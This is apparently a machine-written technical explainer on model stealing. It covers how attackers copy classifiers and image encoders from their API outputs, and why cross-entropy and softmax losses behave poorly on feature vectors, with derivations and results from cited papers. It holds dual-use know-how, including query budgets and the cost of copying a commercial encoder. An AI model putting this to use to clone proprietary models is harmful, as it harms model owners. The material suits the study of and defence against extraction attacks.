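# Why classifier model-stealing losses fail on feature vectors, and how copying an encoder differs from copying a classifier

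## What model stealing is, and what a service returns when queried

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is the training of a copy of a machine-learning model from that model's answers to queries. The attacker never sees the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) or its training data, and only needs to be able to send inputs and receive outputs, as any paying customer can. The model under attack is the *target*, which papers also call the victim, teacher or oracle. The copy is the *surrogate*, also called the substitute, clone or student.

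The most obvious motive for stealing a model is to save money. *ArmSSL* (2026), a paper on watermarking image models, gives the example of SEER, which Meta trained on a billion images using 512 graphics processors, and puts the cloud bill for training at that scale above $500,000. A copy can cost a few dollars in query fees. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) describe a second motive, which they call reconnaissance. An attacker can search the copy for inputs that fool it, then try them on the original.

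*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) traces the first attack of this kind on a machine-learning service to Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Most later attacks copied classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Companies also sell access to encoders, which return a long list of numbers with no classes attached. Methods built for classifiers may not work on encoders.

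### Query, record, train

The attacker first collects a set of inputs, called the *surrogate dataset*. For an image model, these are ordinary unlabelled pictures. The attacker sends each picture to the target through its API, the interface by which one program calls another, and stores the output with the picture. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the same pictures by ordinary supervised learning, with the stored outputs in place of human-made labels. An optimiser adjusts the surrogate's parameters until its outputs are close to the stored ones.

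In symbols, let $f_t$ be the target, $f_s$ the surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ the queries. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, write the training step as a minimisation, which in this notation reads

$$\min_{f_s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(f_s(x_i),\, f_t(x_i)\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ takes the surrogate's answer and the target's answer for one input and returns a single number, which should be small when the two match and large when they don't. The attacker has to choose a loss that fits the kind of answer the target returns, but the rest of the procedure is much the same for every kind.

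The attacker's pictures don't have to match the target's training pictures, and the surrogate doesn't have to share the target's design. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, copied three of their own image encoders using between 2,500 and 5,250 pictures from ImageNet, a large public photo collection. The targets had learned from other datasets, each twenty times the size of the set used to copy them. Services usually charge for each query and may limit the number, so *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of queries as a budget that the attacker tries to use well.

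Much recent work on model stealing targets large language models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compare six ways of copying a language model that returns only text, using 1,000 queries by default. Companies report much larger attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributes to three other AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation to extract its models' reasoning, which is normally hidden from users. Training one model on another's outputs also has a legitimate use, distillation, by which laboratories routinely make smaller versions of their own models. A text answer is a string of choices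 from a fixed vocabulary, so for choosing a loss it is closer to a class label than to an encoder's output.

### One photograph, three answers

The example here is a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a cat from CIFAR10, a public dataset of pictures in ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

A classifier service may return only a label, such as "cat". Many real services do this, as *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) points out, but several earlier studies assumed that the attacker would see more than the label.

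A more informative service returns *confidence scores*, one for each class. For this photograph they might be 0.83 for cat, 0.12 for dog, 0.02 for frog, 0.01 each for bird, deer and horse, and zero for the remaining four. The scores are never negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over the classes. A bare label can be written in the same format, with a 1 for cat and a 0 for each of the other nine classes, which is called one-hot encoding. Jagielski and colleagues list several outputs in between, such as the top label with its score or the few highest scores. They also list logits, the raw values that a classifier computes before rescaling them into probabilities. A logit can be any real number, but it still corresponds to a named class.

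An encoder returns a *feature vector* for the same photograph. The CIFAR10 encoders in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) return 512 numbers, and the larger ImageNet encoder returns 2,048. The vector for the cat might begin 0.41, 0, 2.73, 0.08. These numbers need not sum to one, and each can be larger than one or, depending on the encoder's design, negative. No entry stands for "cat" or anything else that has a name.

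### How an encoder learns to place similar pictures together

An encoder is useful because its vectors serve many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind during training. The encoders in this literature mostly learn by self-supervision, which means they train on unlabelled data and the training signal comes from structure in the data itself. Contrastive learning is a common way to do this for images.

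SimCLR, the contrastive method behind most of the targets that Liu and colleagues trained, works on batches of pictures. It makes two random variants of each picture by data augmentation, such as flipping it, cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey. The encoder converts each variant into a vector, and a small extra network, which developers usually discard after training, prepares the vectors for comparison. The loss is low when the vectors for two variants of the same picture point in nearly the same direction and the vectors for different pictures point in different directions. A batch of 256 pictures gives 512 variants, so training moves each variant's vector towards one other and away from the remaining 510. If training only moved vectors together, the encoder could reach a low loss by returning the same vector for every input, a failure that Dziedzic and colleagues describe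 as collapse.

After enough training, the cat photograph, its mirror image and its greyscale version have vectors close together in the 512-dimensional space, and a photograph of a truck has a vector farther away. Photographs of other cats tend to have vectors nearby too, even though no one labelled any image "cat". The information in a feature vector therefore lies largely in its position relative to other vectors, and a single entry contains very little of it on its own.

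### Buying answers and buying vectors

The provider of a classifier service has already chosen the task and the list of classes. The customer sends a picture and receives the finished answer, either a label such as "cat" or a set of scores.

Customers of an encoder service choose the task and do the final classification themselves. For example, a firm that wants to recognise traffic signs sends its own labelled pictures to the service, receives a feature vector for each, and trains a *downstream classifier* that maps vectors to the names of signs. To classify a new picture, the firm gets its vector from the service and passes it to the classifier. Downstream classifiers are small because the encoder has already extracted useful features. Liu and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, while Sha and colleagues use a single linear layer.

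Sha and colleagues name Cohere, OpenAI and Clarifai as companies that sell feature vectors for text or images. Text encoders face the same threat as image encoders. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which researchers copied sentence encoders through an interface that returned only vectors.

The prices at Clarifai, an image-recognition company, give an idea of the incentive. When Liu and colleagues tested its general-purpose image encoder, the company charged 3.20 dollars per 1,000 queries. Building and testing four downstream classifiers in the honest way took one query for each of about 291,000 pictures and cost 931.60 dollars. Copying the encoder took 5,000 queries and cost 16 dollars, after which further vectors were free apart from the attacker's own computing. The classifiers built on the copy reached between 95% and 102% of the accuracy of those built on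 the original. (The researchers told Clarifai about the weakness.)

### What counts as a successful copy

Even for a classifier, which has one task, success can be measured in two ways. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish *accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the surrogate labels correctly, from *fidelity*, the share on which it gives the same label as the target, right or wrong. Sha and colleagues call fidelity *agreement*. In one CIFAR10 experiment by Jagielski's team, a surrogate trained on 4,000 answers labeled 86.5% of the test images correctly and matched the target's label on 87.4%.

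A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to study the copy to fool the original cares more about agreement, since a faithful copy has to repeat the original's mistakes. Perfect agreement is not realistic, because training is partly random. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues found that even an attacker with the target's exact training data reached only about 93.4% agreement for this reason.

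An encoder gives no right or wrong answers of its own, so researchers can score it only through something built on top of it. The attacker, for their part, may not know at the time of copying which tasks the copy will later serve. The usual solution is to take several labelled datasets and, for each, train one downstream classifier $g_t$ on the target's vectors and another, $g_s$, on the surrogate's. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, the three measures are

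$$\text{Target accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(g_t(f_t(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Stolen accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(g_s(f_s(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(g_s(f_s(x_i)) = g_t(f_t(x_i))\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Target accuracy tells the reader how good the original was. A stolen accuracy of 75% is an excellent result if the target reached 75% and a poor one if it reached 95%.

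Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of target encoders and their stolen copies, called surrogates, on datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. For a target trained on the STL10 dataset, the target reached 75.0% on traffic signs and the surrogate reached 74.6%, which looks like a near-perfect copy. On house numbers, the target reached 57.0% and the surrogate reached 73.5%. They suspect the surrogate did better there because the house-number pictures resemble the ImageNet pictures used for copying more than the target's own training data.

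This helps a thief, but it also means that the surrogate is a less faithful copy than the ratio of the two accuracies suggests. If one classifier is right 16.5 percentage points more often than the other, the two must give different answers on at least 16.5% of the test pictures, so agreement cannot have exceeded 83.5%. Sha and colleagues did find accuracy and agreement closely correlated across their own experiments, and in many settings either is an adequate guide to the other, but the house-number result shows that a surrogate can have high accuracy without equally high agreement. Four image-classification tasks are also a small sample of what a customer might do with an encoder.

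### The claim about losses

The standard description of model stealing still focuses on classifiers. In their formal account, Wang and Luan consider targets that return either probability vectors or top labels, and give distillation loss and cross-entropy as examples of a suitable loss. They mention encoder copying only briefly, among attacks that exploit extra signals. Zhao and colleagues list self-supervised models among the more specialised targets of recent work.

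Liu and colleagues write in *StolenEncoder* that the loss used for a label or a set of confidence scores is "insufficient to measure a feature vector", and that attacks extended from classifiers to encoders therefore perform worse.

That is two claims, one mathematical and one experimental. The mathematical claim is that classification losses such as cross-entropy and KL divergence compare probability distributions over classes, and a feature vector is not such a distribution. The experimental claim depends on what "extending" a classifier attack means. An attacker could keep the classification loss and force the feature vector into the format it requires, or keep only the query-and-train procedure and use a loss that accepts arbitrary vectors. Sha and colleagues do the second, and they also call this a conventional attack. They treat the target's vector as the correct answer and train with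 mean squared error, the average squared difference between entries. A bad result with the classification loss would be little evidence of how well an attack with a different loss would work.

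## How a classifier is copied from labels or confidence scores

Attackers who copy a classifier usually train the surrogate with cross-entropy, the same loss that developers use to train classifiers. Cross-entropy compares probabilities, so the surrogate must first convert its raw outputs into probabilities.

### Softmax and cross-entropy

For a task with $K$ classes, the surrogate computes $K$ logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

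$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the $q_i$ add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the $q_i$, because the constant cancels, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

If the target returns just a label $y$, the cross-entropy loss for that query is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_y,$$

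which is zero when the surrogate gives class $y$ a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. If the target returns full confidence scores $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log q_k.$$

Putting a one-hot label in place of $p$ gives back the first formula. With full scores the smallest possible loss is usually above zero. It equals the entropy of the target's scores, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, and the surrogate reaches it when $q = p$. Subtracting the entropy leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

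$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero for a perfect match. The entropy depends only on the target, so it has no effect on the gradient, and the two losses train the surrogate identically. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, make this point about the loss in their own attack on image classifiers.

The gradient tells the optimiser how to change each logit, and here it is very simple. Since $\log q_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the target's scores sum to one, the loss can be rewritten as

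$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{k} p_k z_k + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

The gradient on each logit is the surrogate's probability minus the target's. Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it raises a logit when the surrogate's probability is too low and lowers it when the probability is too high.

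### What the scores add to the label

Suppose the target classifier has three classes, and the attacker sends it the cat photograph. The target's scores are 0.70 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.02 for truck. The half-trained surrogate's logits for the same classes are 2, 1 and 1.

| Class | Surrogate's logit | Surrogate's probability | Gradient with the label "cat" | Target's score | Gradient with full scores |
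|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.576 | −0.424 | 0.70 | −0.124 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.212 | +0.212 | 0.28 | −0.068 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.212 | +0.212 | 0.02 | +0.192 |

With the label alone, the loss is $-\log 0.576 = 0.551$ (in natural logarithms), and the optimiser lowers the copy's scores for dog and truck by the same amount. With the target's full scores, the cross-entropy is 0.851, of which 0.684 is the target's entropy and 0.167 is the KL divergence. The optimiser then lowers the copy's score for truck but raises its score for dog, because the target gives dog a higher probability than the copy does.

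On this one picture, the hard-label loss keeps falling as the cat logit rises further above the others, so no finite logits minimize it. The loss on the full scores reaches its minimum when the cat logit is 0.92 above the dog logit and 3.56 above the truck logit. One set of scores therefore fixes two real numbers, while a label only picks one of three options.

According to *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), confidence scores help because they carry information about decision boundaries, the borders where a classifier's answer changes. High probabilities for several classes suggest that the picture lies near a boundary, which a label alone doesn't show.

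In most experiments, this extra information helps. On a target with 256 object classes, Orekondy and colleagues found that a surrogate trained on labels alone reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of one trained on full scores. Training on the two highest scores raised this to 0.91 times, and training on the five highest raised it to 0.96. Rounding every score to two decimals lowered accuracy by only about 1%. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) attacked CIFAR10 classifiers carrying four existing kinds of watermark, hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise a copy. In their basic attack, surrogates reached 85.4% to 88.7% accuracy from full scores and 80.1% to 83.2% from labels.

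*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists six earlier papers that compared copying from labels with copying from scores, and scores worked better in all six. There is at least one exception. Wang and Luan copied a classifier of medical images using pictures very unlike its training data, and labels beat full scores by roughly two to three percentage points. Both surrogates were poor, with around 40% accuracy or less against the target's 85.7%, so the result may reflect badly chosen queries more than any advantage of labels. The finer detail in the target's scores may also mean little for pictures so unlike its training data.

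### Why these losses suit a classifier

Cross-entropy compares the target's score at each position with the surrogate's probability at the same position. This makes sense only if each position stands for the same class in both models. Orekondy and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know what the outputs mean. Their attack still works because each position stands for the same class on every query.

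Softmax also makes the class probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "cat" lowers that of "dog" or "truck". This is right when a picture belongs to exactly one class. The target's answers must also form a probability distribution, as confidence scores do, because the derivation of the gradient relied on their summing to one.

The remaining assumption is that the loss compares the same numbers that decide the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target. This holds for a classifier because the surrogate's predicted class is the one with the highest $q_i$. By Pinsker's inequality, no class's probability can differ between the two models by more than $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. In the example, the target's probability for cat is 0.42 higher than for dog. Once the KL divergence is below 0.088, neither probability can be off by as much as 0.21, so the surrogate must also answer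 "cat". It may do so at a higher divergence, as it already does in the table. A low loss on the queries doesn't guarantee a low loss on new pictures, but the loss is still a relevant measure because it compares probabilities for the classes the copy is meant to predict. None of these properties is guaranteed for an encoder's feature vector.

### Distillation and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued for training a small network on a large one's scores because the probabilities the large network gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. In their example, a network will rarely confuse a BMW with a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to confuse one with a carrot.

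The trouble is that a well-trained classifier is often so confident that these probabilities almost vanish. A network's scores might make one handwritten 2 a thousand times likelier to be a 3 than a 7, and another 2 the reverse, with neither wrong answer above one in a million. That is useful information about the shapes of the two digits, but differences this small barely affect the gradient $q_i - p_i$. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

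$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At $T=4$, the target's scores in the three-class example change from 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 to 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19. The small network trains at the same temperature and is then used at $T=1$.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. Also training the smaller network to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20 cut its errors to 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one parameter, its overall bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's scores on other digits.

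Unlike a laboratory distilling its own model, an attacker can't see the target's logits and usually has no true labels, but can still soften the target's scores with a temperature $T$. Raising each returned score to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives exactly the same distribution as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. Jagielski and colleagues did this with $T=1.5$ when they copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. If a service rounds a small score to zero, it stays zero at any temperature.

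### The high-temperature limit

Hinton and colleagues also showed that distillation turns into a different, simpler loss as the temperature rises. Let $v_i$ be the target's logits, and let $p$ and $q$ now be the two softened distributions. Dividing the logits by $T$ puts a factor of $1/T$ in front of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i).$$

Here $q_i$ comes from the surrogate's logits by the softmax formula with temperature, and $p_i$ comes from the target's logits in the same way.

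When $T$ is much larger than the logits, every exponent in the two softmax formulas is close to zero, and $e^{x}$ is approximately $1+x$. This gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1 + z_i/T}{K + \sum_j z_j/T} - \frac{1 + v_i/T}{K + \sum_j v_j/T}\right).$$

Now centre both sets of logits by subtracting each set's mean, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Both sums in the denominators become zero, and

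$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{K T^2}\,(z_i - v_i).$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of $\tfrac12\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$, so at high temperature distillation approaches squared-error matching of the centred logits. In the three-class example, the differences $z_i - v_i$ are −0.82 for cat, −0.91 for dog and 1.73 for truck. The dog logit therefore gets a slightly bigger upward push than the cat logit in the high-temperature limit, whereas cat got the bigger push at $T=1$.

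*A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) proves that distillation is equivalent to matching logits only at infinite temperature and when the two sets of logits start with equal means. The entries of the distillation gradient always sum to zero, so the loss does nothing to close a gap between the means, whereas squared error on uncentred logits penalises that gap.

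Hinton and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on the size of the small network. A network with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while one with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. Lower temperatures largely ignore very negative logits, which may be noise or may be useful. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, used the high-temperature limit, training on squared error between logits, and this outperformed KL divergence. So a distance loss can also copy a classifier well, though the logits it matches still belong to classes and the largest one still determines the answer.

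### From solving equations to training on answers

The first attacks on commercial prediction services used confidence scores to solve for a model's parameters. Logistic regression, a two-class model, has one weight per input feature and a constant, so a model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknown parameters. Each returned probability gives one linear equation in these parameters, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, recovered such models with 41 queries on average and estimated the cost on Google's service at less than ten cents.

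The equations for a neural network's parameters can't be solved directly, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for parameters that minimised the logistic loss on the returned probabilities. This loss is cross-entropy with the full scores as targets. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that matched the target on 99.96% of test inputs. When the service returned only labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

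*Knockoff Nets* aimed only to produce a model that behaved similarly to the target, without recovering its parameters. Orekondy and colleagues queried four image classifiers with 60,000 random ImageNet pictures each and trained surrogates that reached 0.82 to 0.96 times the targets' accuracy. One target identified 200 bird species, only about 1% of which appear among ImageNet's categories, but its surrogate still scored 68.0% against the target's 76.5%. As with the missing 3s, the target's scores on other pictures carried information about classes that the surrogate had hardly seen. The procedure is still standard. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses it alongside plain training on returned scores.

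Later work made better use of each query. Jagielski and colleagues trained their copy on unlabelled pictures as well as the target's answers, and reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR10 with 250 queries, more than ordinary training reached with 4,000. Researchers also still pursue the older goal of recovering the parameters themselves. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) does this from labels alone with over 98% agreement, so far on very small networks with 16 units per layer.

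### What makes an attack succeed

By 2025 there were dozens of such attacks but little agreement on what made them work. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another, because the attackers' data, knowledge and query budgets differed so much.

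*Attackers Can Do Better* varied these conditions systematically. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR10 targets that returned only labels. One was SimpleNet, a small network with 91.8% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s, which are larger, one trained from scratch (93.6%) and one pretrained on ImageNet (97.1%). They ran 180 attacks on each target, combining three surrogate designs, three sources of pictures, five query limits from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing what to send.

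The choice of query pictures made a large difference. With 45,000 queries to the most accurate target, a ResNet-18 surrogate reached 95.4% agreement using CIFAR10 pictures, 91.8% using a related public dataset and 74.0% using artificial images. Pretraining the surrogate on ImageNet mattered even more when queries were scarce. With 1,000 CIFAR10 pictures, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.7% agreement and a SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch reached 48.2%, though the two also differ in architecture.

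More accurate targets were easier to copy faithfully. When the surrogate had the target's design and 45,000 CIFAR10 pictures, agreement was 90.6%, 93.5% and 96.8% for the three targets, in each case just below the target's accuracy. The surrogates reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a target's accuracy limits how faithful a copy can be. Their results show a tendency more than a strict limit, since in one run a ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the test pictures, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. The three targets also differ in design and prior training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

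*Examining the Threat Landscape* reports that a large pre-trained surrogate, given 5,000 label-only queries, agreed with a target of its own type on 94.3% of CIFAR10 test images, but with a ResNet-18 target on only 73.2%. The paper attributes the gap to what the large models learn in pre-training, which both attacker and owner can use. But the owner had trained only the last layer of that ResNet-18, and its accuracy was just 80.7%. When all its layers were trained, its accuracy rose to 96.5% and agreement rose to at least 90%, so much of the original gap probably came from the target's errors.

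Oliynyk and colleagues examined five factors: the target's properties, the surrogate's design, prior training, the attacker's images, and the query budget and strategy. They did not examine the choice of loss.

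## What goes wrong when a classification loss is applied to a feature vector

An attacker who has code for copying classifiers might try to reuse it on an encoder. The target returns a feature vector $t = (t_1,\dots,t_K)$ and the surrogate returns a vector $s$ of the same length, where $K$ is 512 for the CIFAR10 encoders. Cross-entropy needs a label or a set of probabilities, so the attacker has to turn the features into one or the other. Three obvious ways to do this are to treat the position of the largest feature as a label, put the raw features where the confidence scores would go, or apply softmax to both vectors and compare the probabilities.

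Liu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of such methods to cross-entropy being designed for classifiers, but they don't derive a reason. The derivation is short, and parts of it appear in papers about class scores and attention scores, which also pass through softmax; the same algebra applies to features. It shows that a label or raw features give the surrogate the wrong target, while applying softmax to both vectors can work well or badly depending on how large the features are.

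### The largest feature as a label

Suppose an encoder returns three features instead of 512, and its vector for the cat photograph is (8, 2, 0). The label is "position 1" and the loss is $-\log q_1$, where $q$ is the softmax of the surrogate's vector. This loss depends only on how much the surrogate's first feature exceeds each of the other two. An exact copy, (8, 2, 0), has a loss of 0.0028. The incorrect vector (20, 0, 0) has a lower loss, about 0.000000004, so training can move the surrogate away from an exact copy.

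A label with 512 possible values carries at most nine bits of information. It also distorts the similarities between pictures, which are mainly what make a feature vector useful. For example, the vectors (8, 2, 0) and (8, 0, 7) get the same label although they are 7.3 apart in $\ell_2$ (straight-line) distance, while (5.1, 5.0, 0) and (5.0, 5.1, 0) get different labels although they are 0.14 apart.

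An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows roughly how much information this discards. To test a possible defence, they set every feature to zero except the $k$ largest in absolute value, then trained and tested downstream classifiers on the result. With all 512 features, their three target encoders reached 75.0%, 79.7% and 80.7% accuracy on traffic signs. With only the largest feature, accuracy fell to 18.6%, 16.7% and 26.3%, even though the classifiers still had that feature's value, which a label alone would not include. With the 100 largest features, accuracy was within about three and a half points of the original, so the useful information was spread over many features.

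### Raw features in place of scores

The cross-entropy formula will run with any numbers in place of the target's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{raw}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \log q_k .$$

If no feature is negative, let $S=\sum_k t_k$ be their sum and assume it is above zero. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{raw}} = S\left(-\sum_{k} \frac{t_k}{S}\log q_k\right),$$

and the expression in brackets is an ordinary cross-entropy with the scores $t_k/S$. Its minimum is at $q = t/S$. For the target vector (8, 2, 0) that is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and (4, 1, 0) and (80, 20, 0) have the same minimum. The surrogate therefore learns the proportions between features and not their scale. The factor $S$ only makes pictures with large features count for more during training.

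The attacker must also choose which surrogate output to use as the feature vector. The softmax output $q$ is a rescaled version of the target's vector. The raw output $s$ approaches the logarithm of the target's features plus an unknown constant, since $q_1/q_2 = 4$ requires $s_1 - s_2 = \log 4$. If the target's third feature were exactly zero, $s_3$ would have to go to minus infinity.

Negative features break the loss altogether. If the target vector is (8, 2, −1), the loss is

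$$-8\log q_1 - 2\log q_2 + \log q_3,$$

and the last term falls without limit as $q_3$ approaches zero. With $q_1$ and $q_2$ close to 0.8 and 0.2 and $q_3 = e^{-100}$, the loss is about −95, and pushing $q_3$ lower reduces it further. The optimiser has no minimum to find. For the same reason *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines the KL loss only for vectors with no negative entries.

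How much this matters depends on the encoder. A standard ResNet ends by averaging outputs that are never negative, so its features can't be negative either. Encoders that end in a linear layer usually return both positive and negative features.

### Softmax on both vectors

Softmax accepts negative numbers, so negative features are no longer a problem. The attacker computes $p=\text{softmax}(t)$ and $q=\text{softmax}(s)$ and trains on the KL divergence between them. This is knowledge distillation with features in place of logits.

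Let $d = s - t$ be the surrogate's error in each feature. To see how the loss depends on $d$, write $A(z)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so that $\log p_i = t_i - A(t)$ and $\log q_i = s_i - A(s)$. Subtracting gives

$$\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} = A(s) - A(t) - d_i .$$

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity with weights $p_i$, which sum to one, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = A(s) - A(t) - \sum_i p_i d_i .$$

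The first two terms combine, because $e^{s_i} = e^{t_i}e^{d_i}$ and $e^{t_i}/\sum_j e^{t_j} = p_i$. The result is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \log\Big(\sum_i p_i e^{d_i}\Big) - \sum_i p_i d_i .$$

*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) uses the version with $A$ for attention scores, which set how much weight a language model gives each word in its input. *JuDi* (2026), a paper on generating text faster, proves it for a language model's scores over its vocabulary.

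For small errors the formula becomes simpler. Replacing $e^{d_i}$ by $1 + d_i + d_i^2/2$ and $\log(1+x)$ by $x - x^2/2$, and dropping terms of third order and above, gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac12\left[\sum_i p_i d_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i d_i\Big)^2\right] = \frac12\,\text{Var}_p(d).$$

The loss is approximately half the variance of the errors across features, with each feature weighted by its softmax probability. *ADPO* (2025), a paper on training language models on preferences, gives the same approximation for its own scores.

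Conangla Planes also proves bounds on this approximation. If the largest and smallest errors differ by $R$, the KL divergence lies between $(R-1+e^{-R})/R^2$ and $(e^R-1-R)/R^2$ times the variance. For $R=0.1$ these factors are 0.484 and 0.517, so half the variance is a very close approximation. For $R=4$ they are 0.19 and 3.10, so the variance gives only a rough estimate of the divergence.

### A constant shift costs nothing

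If the surrogate adds the same number $c$ to every feature, then $d_i = c$ for all $i$, and the exact formula gives a loss of $\log e^c - c = 0$, however large $c$ is. Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, point out that class logits can be shifted in the same way without changing the loss.

This freedom is harmless in a classifier, but a feature vector is the input to another model, which may well depend on the constant. Such shifts do occur in training. Kim and colleagues found that when they trained a student network with KL divergence at high temperatures, the sum of its logits moved far from zero, although the teacher's stayed near zero.

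The KL divergence is above zero whenever the errors on two features differ, because the exponential function curves upward. A surrogate that reached a KL divergence of exactly zero on a picture would therefore have every difference between features right, and could be wrong only by a constant added to all of them. The problem with the softmax loss is mostly how it weights errors before the divergence reaches zero.

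### Low-valued features barely count

The weights $p_i$ are proportional to $e^{t_i}$, so a target feature that is larger than another by 2 gets 7.4 times the weight, and one that is larger by 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight. For the target vector (8, 2, 0), the weights are 0.9972, 0.0025 and 0.0003.

Suppose the surrogate swaps the last two features and returns (8, 0, 2). The errors are 0, −2 and 2, and the $\ell_2$ distance is 2.83. Both vectors contain the same three numbers, so $A(s)=A(t)$ and the KL divergence is just

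$$-\sum_i p_i d_i = 2(0.00247 - 0.00033) \approx 0.0043 .$$

As with logits, the gradient on each feature is $q_i - p_i$. Here it is zero for the first feature and about 0.002 in size for the other two. Half the squared distance would give a gradient of size 2, more than 900 times larger.

Lowering a small feature increases the KL divergence very little. A surrogate that returned (8, 2, −100) would have a KL divergence of only 0.033. Raising a small feature also has little effect until it approaches the largest one. The vector (8, 2, 10) has a KL divergence of 2.1 because its third feature is now the largest.

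The loss also penalizes errors in the largest feature only weakly when that feature dominates this much. Lowering it by 2 has the same effect on the softmax as raising both of the others by 2, and their combined probability is under 0.3%. The surrogate (6, 2, 0) therefore has a KL divergence of only 0.012. In general, a small error $\delta$ in one feature alone adds about $\tfrac12 p_i(1-p_i)\delta^2$ to the KL divergence, which is tiny if $p_i$ is close to zero or one.

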